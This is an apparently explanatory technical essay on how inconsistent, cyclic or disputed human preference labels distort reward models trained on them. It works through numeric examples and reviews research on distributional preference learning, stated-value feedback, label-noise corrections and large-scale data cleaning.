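A supervisor can check a copied form against the original but can't check a rater's preference between two poems this way. A developer who wants to reward good judgement therefore has to reward something else, such as agreement with other raters. Suppose a rater prefers answer A but expects 70% of the others to choose B. If she earns a bonus for matching another rater picked at random, she can expect to earn it 70% of the time by answering B and 30% by answering A. The bonus raises agreement by encouraging her to report what she expects others to choose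 instead of what she prefers.

### What check questions can detect

Hidden check questions avoid this problem by testing attention on pairs with an obvious answer. Suppose a developer mixes ten such pairs into a rater's work and requires at least eight correct answers. A rater who guesses at random passes about 5% of the time, while a careful rater who slips on one pair in twenty passes about 99% of the time. The checks therefore catch guessing well, but they do not measure whether a rater has a settled view on less obvious pairs, because a person can find the check pairs easy and still waver on the rest.

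The kidney experiments allow an estimate of how much each problem contributes. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants departed from their usual choice on at most 1% of presentations of the uncontroversial pairs. Half of all guesses would match the usual choice by chance, so participants with firm preferences guessed on at most about 2% of these presentations. If people guessed equally often on the controversial pairs, guessing would explain about 1 percentage point of the 12 to 14 points of instability there. Guessing may be far more common among raters in a hurry, and the estimate leaves out people who attend to a hard pair but give up before reaching a decision. A bonus might persuade those people to continue, but more thought would not help people who have already thought the pair through and still see no clear winner.

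Paying raters to be consistent when they have no preference would be worse than letting their answers vary. A rater with no view about two explanations could earn a consistency bonus by always choosing the longer one. Her answers would match on every retest and never form a cycle, because explanations can be ranked by length, and a reward model trained on them would learn to score explanations by their length.

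## What does a reward model learn from inconsistent answers?

A reward model gives every answer a score, even when no set of scores fits all the raters' judgements. Training finds the scores with the lowest loss, but the scores don't show which comparisons they misrepresent. Random choices by raters, cyclic preferences, disagreement between raters and errors that few raters notice distort the scores in different ways. Simple arithmetic gives the size of each distortion, assuming there are enough comparisons for chance variation to average out.

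### Random answers shrink gaps

Suppose attentive raters choose A over B 95% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 2.94. If 20% of all answers are coin flips, A's share falls to 86% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%) and the gap falls to 1.82. A still scores higher, but its lead is more than a third smaller. Larger gaps lose a larger proportion of their size:

| Attentive raters choosing A | Gap without coin flips | All answers choosing A | Gap with 20% coin flips |
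|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 86% | 1.82 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89% | 2.11 |

A wins at most 90% of these comparisons, however bad B is, so a reward model fitted to this pair alone learns a reward gap of at most 2.20.

Coin flips also stop the score gaps between answers from adding up. Suppose attentive raters choose A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and A over C 99.7% of the time, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If 20% of the judgements are replaced by coin flips, the shares become 86%, 86% and 90%, and no three scores can produce all of them. The best fit puts A 1.45 above B and B 1.45 above C, which predicts shares of 81%, 81% and 95%. A poor Bradley–Terry fit therefore doesn't prove that any rater's preferences are incoherent.

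If every gap in reward shrank by the same proportion, a developer could compensate by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But raters probably guess more often on pairs that take effort to judge, so guessing shrinks the gaps between those answers more than the gaps between answers that differ in obvious ways.

### Cycles erase preferences or reverse them

Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

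When raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model's loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For example, if raters compare each pair of answers A, B and C 100 times, A might win 70 times against B and 30 times against C, for a total of 100 wins. If B wins 70 times against C, then B and C also win 100 each. The model predicts these totals only if it gives all three answers equal scores.

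An uneven cycle can do more damage, because the fitted ranking may contradict more majorities than it has to. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. Per 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 130, C wins 90 and B wins 80, so the fit ranks them A, C, B. That order contradicts two of the three majorities, B over C and C over A. The order A, B, C would contradict only C over A.

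*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits a set of comparisons into a transitive part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. If the split is applied to the log-odds in the uneven example, the cyclic part adds 1.15 to each step around the cycle, and the transitive part puts A 0.74 above C and C 0.30 above B. In the even cycle, the transitive part is zero.

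Other scoring rules cannot represent a cycle either, according to a proof in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025).

To represent a cycle, a model needs more than one number per answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a list of numbers. With two numbers, $x$ and $y$, the log-odds that A beats B are

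$$x_A y_B - y_A x_B$$

Three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.99 reproduce the 70% cycle. This kind of model was almost perfectly accurate on a set of cyclic preferences that the researchers assembled, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing. But representing a cycle doesn't show which answer a chatbot should give, because every answer in it loses to another.

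Models that can represent intransitive preferences are also harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that no such model with a fixed set of parameters can have a concave log-likelihood. Concavity ensures that fitting cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. Losing this guarantee matters less for reward models, because neural network training already lacks it.

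Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed pooled votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots, and found more cyclic structure than sampling noise would produce. Xing attributes this to raters examining some pairs more closely than others. But the votes came from many people asking different questions, so disagreement between users could also have produced the cycles.

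### Disagreement becomes a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data used to train the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed or a passing error of judgement. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

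Suppose 60% of raters consistently rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% consistently rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but 60% actually choose A. Without C in the data, A would score 0.41 higher than B. A developer can therefore change which of two good answers scores higher by adding a worse one to the data.

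Whether B should win depends on how strong each group's preferences are. Suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 10 and 5. B then averages 9.4 and A averages 6. If the larger group's values are instead 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group's are 1, 3 and 2, A averages 6.4 and B averages 1.8. Both cases produce the same comparisons if raters always choose the answer they value more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

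They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including this information lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2 units, but the answer with the information loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 below an answer that leaves the information out.

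Hidden context doesn't always cause this kind of error. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted model ranks answers by average utility if hidden context adds random variation with the same distribution to every answer, and that distribution meets mild conditions. Ordinary slips may come close to varying this evenly, but the grant information does not, because its value varies far more between users than the value of most other advice.

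The Borda count also lets raters improve their favourite answer's ranking by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three answers, the larger group could claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first with 60%. Raters would need to know roughly how others were answering to do this deliberately, and few paid raters have a reason to try.

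The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model usually sees each pair once and must estimate new answers' scores from their text. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports another objection, from Dai and Fleisig (2024), that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce a vast number of answers and changes as developers collect data. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the direction of the distortion than about its size in a particular model.

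### Scoring with a range instead of a number

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible values for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

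where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, A wins only 64% of the time. Another version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several fixed values.

The researchers tested both versions on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful one in the other. They pooled the halves without recording which instruction applied, which made the instruction a hidden context. In the version with means and standard deviations, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data. The method had therefore detected the conflict between the instructions without data on which one the raters had followed.

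They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which answer to a harmless request was more helpful. "Cautious" scoring uses the value at the bottom 1% of an answer's range of scores instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
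|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating a range did not by itself reduce the preference for harmful answers. Both new models did worse than the standard one until the researchers switched to cautious scoring. They tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

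Cautious scoring, which judges an answer by the low end of its range of scores, helps against jailbreaks because the answers that receive conflicting judgements are the dangerous ones. It would not help the grant information, which most users find slightly annoying and a minority find extremely useful, because the low end of that range reflects the annoyance.

### Frequent differences look important

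Raters who agree about what makes an answer better may not all notice it. If 95% of raters avoid an answer with a trivial formatting flaw, such as a missing line break, the reward model learns to deduct 2.94 points for the flaw. If 60% of raters notice a dangerous dosage error in another answer and reject it, while the other 40% see no difference and guess, raters avoid the error 80% of the time and the model learns to deduct only 1.39 points.

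A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it may learn a separate penalty for each fault and add them up. In that case, a neatly formatted answer with the wrong dose scores 1.56 higher than a correct answer with the formatting flaw, so the model predicts that 83% of raters would choose the dangerous answer.

A direct comparison would go the other way. If everyone who notices the error rejects it, and 95% of the rest choose by formatting, only 38% of raters choose the dangerous answer. Adding this comparison to the data helps, but possibly not enough. Suppose raters compare all four combinations of good and bad formatting with the right and wrong dose, each pair equally often:

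| Answer | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Right dose, good formatting | 91% |
| Wrong dose, good formatting | 51% |
| Right dose, bad formatting | 49% |
| Wrong dose, bad formatting | 9% |

The dangerous answer still scores slightly higher than the badly formatted correct one, although 62% of raters prefer the correct one when they compare the two directly. It scores higher because it wins easily when good formatting is the only difference, and those wins count as much as any others.

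### What comparisons cannot reveal

The 80% figure for the dosage error has at least two explanations. Most raters may have spotted a grave error while the rest guessed, or everyone may have seen a slight difference that was worth 1.39. Xing calls these cases "hard because hidden" and "hard because close". In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

$$\ell_{AB} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

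$R$ is the value a rater would give an answer after careful thought, $\beta_{AB}$ is how much attention the pair receives, and $\eta_{AB}$ represents habits such as favouring the answer on the left. (This $\beta$ is separate from the penalty for drifting.) Without such habits, raters are as likely to choose the higher-valued answer when the value difference is 1.39 and attention is 1 as when the difference is 13.9 and attention is 0.1. Xing proves that a developer generally cannot separate value, attention and habit using comparisons alone, however many they collect.

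If raters give every pair the same attention, the gaps between scores all grow or shrink together and the order stays the same. Unequal attention can change the order even when most raters choose correctly on every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. B and C share a layout, so raters easily spot C's mistakes and choose B 90% of the time. A's different layout makes it hard to compare, so it beats B only 55% of the time and C only 60%. B's average win rate is then 67.5% and A's is 57.5%, so the fitted model ranks B first.

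Low attention also makes each answer less informative. In Xing's model, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples it. Other measurements, such as response times, can help. In a second dataset, where people compared images or other visual items, Xing found that response times contained information about the size of the difference between the options that single choices did not.

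In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much comparisons can obscure average utility even if every person follows the Bradley–Terry model. They set utilities between 0 and 1 and multiplied the difference in utility between two answers by a number that determines how consistently people choose the one they value more. When that number is 5, someone chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of cases.

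Suppose about 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A. The majority mildly prefers the alternatives but still chooses A 38% of the time. A therefore wins exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the data provide no basis for choosing it. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

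Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.53 at this level of decisiveness. They prove an upper limit of 6.4 for RLHF when there is no limit on how far the trained model can move from the starting model. When it must stay close, RLHF can do far worse, because the reward model may fit poorly on answers that are rarely compared but that the starting model often produces. Their example of this relies on a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model produces, and they leave open what happens when the two match.

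These limits describe the worst possible population. In a small test, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*) used people's real ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. A method that chose the same mix of coffees for everyone had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group. A method that used each person's group memberships reduced this to 1.08. Knowing who is answering removes some of the hidden context, though people within a group can still differ in how much they care.

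Asking each rater to rank three or more answers also reveals more about who disagrees. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, while in a second population half choose A, C, B and half choose B, C, A. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so pooled comparisons cannot distinguish them. Full rankings can, because everyone in the first population puts B in the middle and everyone in the second puts C there. Raheja and Pochhi cite a more general result by Qin and colleagues, which shows that separating types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. Rankings still don't show whether the difference between two neighbouring answers is trivial, such as a missing line break, or dangerous, such as a lethal dose.

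### Asking what an improvement is worth

One solution is to ask raters directly how much better an answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need this information because training involves trade-offs between requests. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives better medical advice and another writes better poems. Two developers can agree on which answer is better in each case but disagree about which improvement matters more. Their comparison data would be identical, so any method that uses only those data must choose the wrong version for at least one of them.

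Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to choose the better answer and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. They then trained a model to predict that amount as the difference between the two answers' scores, minimizing squared error. With enough data, the model learns the average amount. If the 60% of raters who notice the dosage error would pay $100 to avoid it and the rest would pay nothing, the difference is $60. If 95% would pay $1 to avoid the formatting flaw and 5% would pay $1 to keep it, the difference is 90 cents. The dosage error now affects the score more, provided that some raters notice it and state a large enough amount.

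The dataset covers more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and the Anthropic dataset. The five raters, some undergraduates and some freelancers, earned about $15 an hour. They reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time for each pair. The amounts were hypothetical, and for some pairs the researchers asked for values relative to a reference improvement instead of dollar amounts. The researchers also divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation to put the raters on a similar scale.

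The most direct test involved two imaginary chatbots that differed on only three requests. Raters compared the answers to each request, stated amounts and then chose between the chatbots as a whole. With so few requests, training on comparisons amounts to picking the chatbot that wins more of the three, and training on amounts means picking the one with the larger total. The larger total matched the rater's overall choice in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for the number of wins. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, where they were right 91.7% and 33.3% of the time. (Some choices counted as right for both.)

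This is good evidence that stated amounts contain information that wins and losses lack. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers piloted several versions of the test and expanded the one with promising results. Also, the same raters gave both kinds of answer, so some may have remembered their amounts and tried to match them.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on each kind of data, using direct preference optimisation and a version of it adapted to amounts.

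| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs differing in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs differing in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests | 3.8% | 5.9% |

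The model trained on amounts did better on substance and worse on style, which fits the argument. But both models ranked answers barely better than chance overall, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for drifting. With a weaker penalty, the model trained on amounts ranked 65% of pairs correctly and the other model ranked 50% correctly. With a stronger penalty, both ranked only 34% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

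The advantage was clearer in a simulation where another reward model supplied exact differences in value. Training on those differences produced 50% more average reward than training on wins and losses. The simulation doesn't show whether people can supply accurate differences.

Two of the paper's checks on the data are weaker than they look. Whitfill and Slocum take the stated amounts' failure to follow a logistic distribution as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but that model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of the same pair and allows the gaps between different pairs to have any distribution. They also show a randomly chosen example of a high amount to confirm that the numbers make sense, but the worse answer in that example was just a spreadsheet error message, "#NAME?". Anybody would notice that, so the example gives little evidence about whether raters put high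 values on serious faults that are easy to miss.

### Are the amounts consistent across stakes?

The method works only if a given dollar amount represents the same value in every request. Whitfill and Slocum prove that it finds the best model given enough data, but the proof assumes that each stated amount equals the true difference in utility. An improvement worth $5 must be exactly as valuable as five improvements worth $1 each. The test with three requests provides limited support for this assumption, because the totals usually predicted which chatbot a rater preferred. It did not check whether the totals were the right size, or whether they still predicted preferences when one request was thousands of times more important than another.

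The bird survey gives reason for doubt, because people offered hardly any more to save a hundred times as many birds. If a rater understates large differences in the same way, she might offer $2 for a kinder tone and $20 to correct a dangerous dose, even if on reflection she would not accept one dangerous reply in exchange for a thousand kinder ones. A reward model trained on her amounts would assign more total reward to eleven kinder replies, worth $22, than to correcting the dose. A test of which answer she prefers would not reveal the problem, because the dose correction would still have the higher amount in any single comparison.

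It is also unclear whose benefit the raters were putting a price on. A rater who imagines needing the dose herself may offer far more than one who thinks of a stranger, and neither would actually pay or suffer the harm. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of earlier studies to argue that hypothetical and real payments are usually similar. But in Holt and Laury's gambling experiment, people gave similar answers with real and hypothetical money only when the sums were small.

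The paper also doesn't report whether raters gave the same amounts when asked again. Different raters agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set of pairs, but they could earn bonuses for agreeing with each other, which may have raised this figure. Only one rater judged each pair in the training data, so no other rating of that pair could offset a misjudged amount. Under squared error, one careless answer of $1,000 can outweigh hundreds of careful answers, whereas a careless vote counts the same as any other vote.

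## How much does inconsistent feedback harm the trained model, and can training correct for it?

Researchers usually measure the harm by swapping the winner and loser in a known share of comparisons, training on the altered data and recording how much worse the model becomes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping pairs at random as a standard way to imitate labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random swaps imitate careless mistakes reasonably well, but they are a poor imitation of circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) or of disagreement between people with opposing values.

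### What swapped labels do

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong preference labels affect the trained language model. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth about which answers were better. A smaller language model then wrote pairs of answers for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversations. The researchers labelled the pairs using the reward model's scores, made 5–50% of the labels wrong, and trained the smaller model on them by direct preference optimisation. They then counted how often its answers scored higher than those it gave before this training.

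The wrong labels came from three methods: swapping labels at random, adding the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and adding random errors to the answers' scores before comparing them. The last two mostly affect pairs of answers with similar scores. At the same error rate, all three methods did similar damage. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong, but at 50%, where the labels contained no information, it made the model worse.

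Swapped labels can shrink a reward model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers more than they lower its accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the effect of swapping labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A small model, DeBERTa, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels swapped, but its score gap had already halved at 16%. For a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the gap halved at 33%.

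Accuracy holds up better than the score gaps because swapping labels can weaken a preference without reversing it. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and a developer swaps 30% of the labels at random, A still wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model still ranks A above B, but the fitted gap between their scores falls from 1.10 to 0.41. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss this drop. A reward model trained on labels with no information ordered answers by length rather than at random.

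Graded judgements seem about as robust. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench without added noise, 80.4% with a quarter of its graded labels randomised and 75.7% with half randomised. Randomising half the labels is milder than swapping half, since a random label often favours the right answer. When the researchers shifted labels systematically, accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%. This suggests that training can tolerate raters who use a scale differently, but it doesn't show that training can tolerate raters who all miss the same kind of fault.

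These experiments did not concentrate errors on the most important comparisons, and their measures count every comparison or request equally. Suppose 2% of comparisons involve a dangerous mistake, and raters choose the wrong answer in all of those and only those. A reward model that learned every label would score the dangerous answer higher each time, yet still have 98% accuracy against the truth.

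### How many real labels are wrong?

Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark were noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF are noisy. If those were all random errors, the dataset's error rate would be close to the range where Gao and colleagues found that extra errors do the most damage.

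However, such estimates depend on what the researchers treat as the correct answer, and disagreement with an expert or another model may reflect different values. If 39% of labels were random errors, even a perfect model would match only 61% of new labels. But the reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF agreed with raters 72.6% of the time, so random errors in that half cannot be much above 27%. If 39% of the labels there did differ from the answer treated as correct, the remainder would have to be predictable disagreement, which collecting more labels would not average out.

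### When the reward model itself is inconsistent

A reward model can make contradictory judgements even when its raters do not. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, tested this with pairs of similar requests that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for in computing and what ROM stands for. They checked whether a reward model scored the RAM question with the RAM answer higher than the RAM question with the ROM answer, and higher than the ROM question with the RAM answer.

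| | Right answer for the request | Right request for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Standard reward models | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| Reward models with both corrections | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The reward models did little better than guessing, though they ranked 75.6% of ordinary test pairs correctly. One correction replaced words in the training answers with synonyms. The other averaged each answer's score with the scores of very similar training examples. The human figures come from majority votes by three of the researchers on 100 examples.

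The first column is the fairer test because it compares two answers to the same request, which is what the models learned to do. The second compares an answer's scores with different requests, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine because it sets only the score gaps between answers to the same request. The models may have failed the first test because both answers in a training pair usually address the request, so a model can do well in training by recognising good writing without checking that it answers the question.

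To see whether this mattered for a chatbot, Shen and colleagues trained two on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, one using a standard reward model and the other using a reward model further trained on pairs of similar requests. People preferred the second chatbot's answers 42.2% of the time and the first's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The second chatbot also scored higher on usefulness (57.8% compared with 50.9%), but factual accuracy hardly differed.

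This is good evidence that a reward model's faults affect the chatbot, but weaker evidence that consistency caused the improvement, because the second reward model was also trained on extra examples. The experiment did not vary how consistent the human raters were.

### Assuming that some labels are wrong

One correction builds an error rate into the loss. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, the chance that the data record A as the winner is

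$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P(A \text{ over } B) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-P(A \text{ over } B)\big)$$

where $P(A \text{ over } B)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability. Training then fits this formula to the records instead of fitting $P$ directly.

If a fifth of all answers are coin flips, half of those are wrong, so the error rate $\varepsilon$ is 10%. In the earlier example, this cuts A's share from 95% to 86% and the fitted gap from 2.94 to 1.82. Correcting for the 10% error rate recovers the gap of 2.94. If the developer assumes a rate of 5%, the gap is only 2.20. At an assumed rate of 14% or more, no finite gap fits, and training keeps pushing the scores apart.

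This method suits errors that are equally common on every pair. When error rates depend on stakes or difficulty, it can make the scores worse by raising the penalty for a trivial fault more than the penalty for a dangerous one. For example, 95% of raters avoid the formatting flaw, but only 80% avoid the dosage error, because 60% notice it and the rest guess. Assuming a 4% error rate on every pair raises the penalty for the formatting flaw from 2.94 to 4.51, but raises the penalty for the dosage error only from 1.39 to 1.56.

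*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduces a loss that estimates each pair's error rate from features of the data, such as length. In tests with simulated errors, ordinary direct preference optimisation deteriorated quickly as the error rate rose, while the new method performed consistently. If its estimates were right, the method could identify many of the votes for the wrong dose as guesses.

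That rate is hard to find because, as Xing proved, comparisons alone generally cannot separate a minor fault that everyone sees from a serious one that many raters miss. In the simulation, the model could learn the pattern of errors from the features it had. But a dosage error may not change an answer's length or any other obvious feature, so a developer would probably need experts to check a sample of medical answers.

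### Learning which raters to trust

Error rates can also vary between raters. When several people judge the same pairs, a model can estimate which answers are better based on each rater's reliability, then re-estimate each rater's reliability from how often they chose those answers, and repeat. A vote from someone who is wrong 5% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by 19. A vote from someone who is wrong 30% of the time multiplies them by only 2.3, so one reliable rater outweighs three unreliable ones who disagree with her.

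This corrects for careless raters, as long as the developer records who gave each answer and enough of the same items are judged by more than one rater. Ordinary training data often lack that overlap.

Judging reliability by agreement also penalises people with different values. In the example where 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the smaller group agrees with the majority on only one of the three pairs. A model that treats the majority as correct would therefore rate the smaller group as less reliable than people who toss coins, even if its members never change their answers. Asking them the same questions again would show that they are consistent.

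A single reliability figure for each annotator is not much help when errors depend on stakes. An annotator who spots every formatting flaw but no dosage errors would seem reliable if most of the work involved formatting. The developer would need a separate estimate for each topic, including enough difficult medical pairs to measure reliability on medical questions.

### Filtering and relabelling

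A developer can also try to remove errors instead of modelling them. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose true scores were far apart. When errors had clustered on close pairs, a suitable cut-off improved the trained model even though it removed more than half the pairs. It did not help against random swaps, which are equally common on close and distant pairs. Stronger penalties for drifting from the starting model generally did not help either.

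The filter used the true scores, which a real developer does not have. A filter based on raters' agreement could keep a spelling mistake that nearly everyone marks down and discard a serious error that raters disagree about.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a much larger clean-up, covering 40 million comparisons from public datasets:

1. Language models describe each pair, including whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is and what a good answer needs.
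2. A team of fewer than 20 raters checks some of the pairs using these descriptions, search engines and other language models.
3. The researchers train a Bradley–Terry reward model and find the checked pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about. They retrieve similar unchecked pairs, which language models then label with human-checked examples as a guide. They repeat this process eight times.
4. For tens of millions of remaining pairs, a second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, helps filter the labels. A pair passes if its label agrees with this model and with either the first reward model or the language-model judges.

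The best standard model in the series, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks. The researchers then added discarded pairs to the training data with the winners and losers swapped, and the average rose to 88.6%. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs brought almost no improvement.

The gain from swapping labels is weak evidence that human raters were often wrong. Liu and colleagues had moved the human-labelled pairs into the first three steps, so the labels in the large final pool came from automatic methods.

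The clean-up resolves conflicting labels by making them match the reward models' scores. Suppose the data contain A over B, B over C and C over A. If the second reward model scores A above B and B above C, its scores match the first two labels and contradict the third. The pipeline can then discard the third pair or record A as its winner. This check removes every cycle, because scores cannot form one. That helps if the cycle came from a mistake, but it also erases a cycle that correctly describes someone's preferences.

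Liu and colleagues support their claim of better consistency by measuring agreement with human-checked labels. Language models guided by people and similar examples reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without language-model tools. But the reference labels came from people who had used such tools and guidance, which favours the first method. Agreement also does not measure how many cycles the data contained before or after cleaning.

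The human checks may offer more protection against high-stakes errors than the automatic filter. In one test, raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model's average score by 0.4 points, while raters with descriptions, guidelines and outside tools improved it by 3.2 points. The groups of pairs differed slightly, which could explain the 0.4-point gain but not the larger one. A rater who looks up a dose can correct a wrong label even when other raters agree on it.

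### Whose answers does a filter remove?

Filtering for agreement can remove legitimate minority views. If a filter swaps every vote that disagrees with the majority in the college-advice example, the answer without information about grants wins all the comparisons instead of 80%, and the data contain no sign that anyone wanted that information. Removing whole raters carries a similar risk. In Ghafouri and colleagues' simulation, dropping less consistent raters changed some majority harm labels.

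Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may not fully capture minority preferences. Their raters also discarded pairs when they could not decide which answer was better, which makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes cases where both answers may be defensible.

A defender of filtering can reply that a vote for the wrong dose is a factual error rather than a minority value, which is a good argument for treating factual questions differently from matters of taste. The labels from the first step of the Skywork clean-up could help separate the two, since human checkers agreed with 87% of the objectivity labels and 91% of the controversy labels.

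But the majority can be wrong on factual questions too. In the earlier example, raters chose between a badly formatted correct answer and a neat one with a dangerous dose. If 40% of them noticed the dose instead of 60%, only 43% would choose the correct answer. A filter that follows the majority would then reverse every correct vote.

### Doing without a single score

A general preference model takes two answers to a request and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it does not have to give each answer a single score, so it can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model by Zhang and colleagues, for example, gives each answer a list of numbers.

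A developer then needs a training goal other than the highest score. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed. It treats training as a game in which two chatbots answer the same request and the preference model estimates which answer people would choose. The aim is to find a chatbot $\pi^*$ that no other chatbot $\pi$ can beat more than half the time:

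$$P(\pi^* \text{ over } \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

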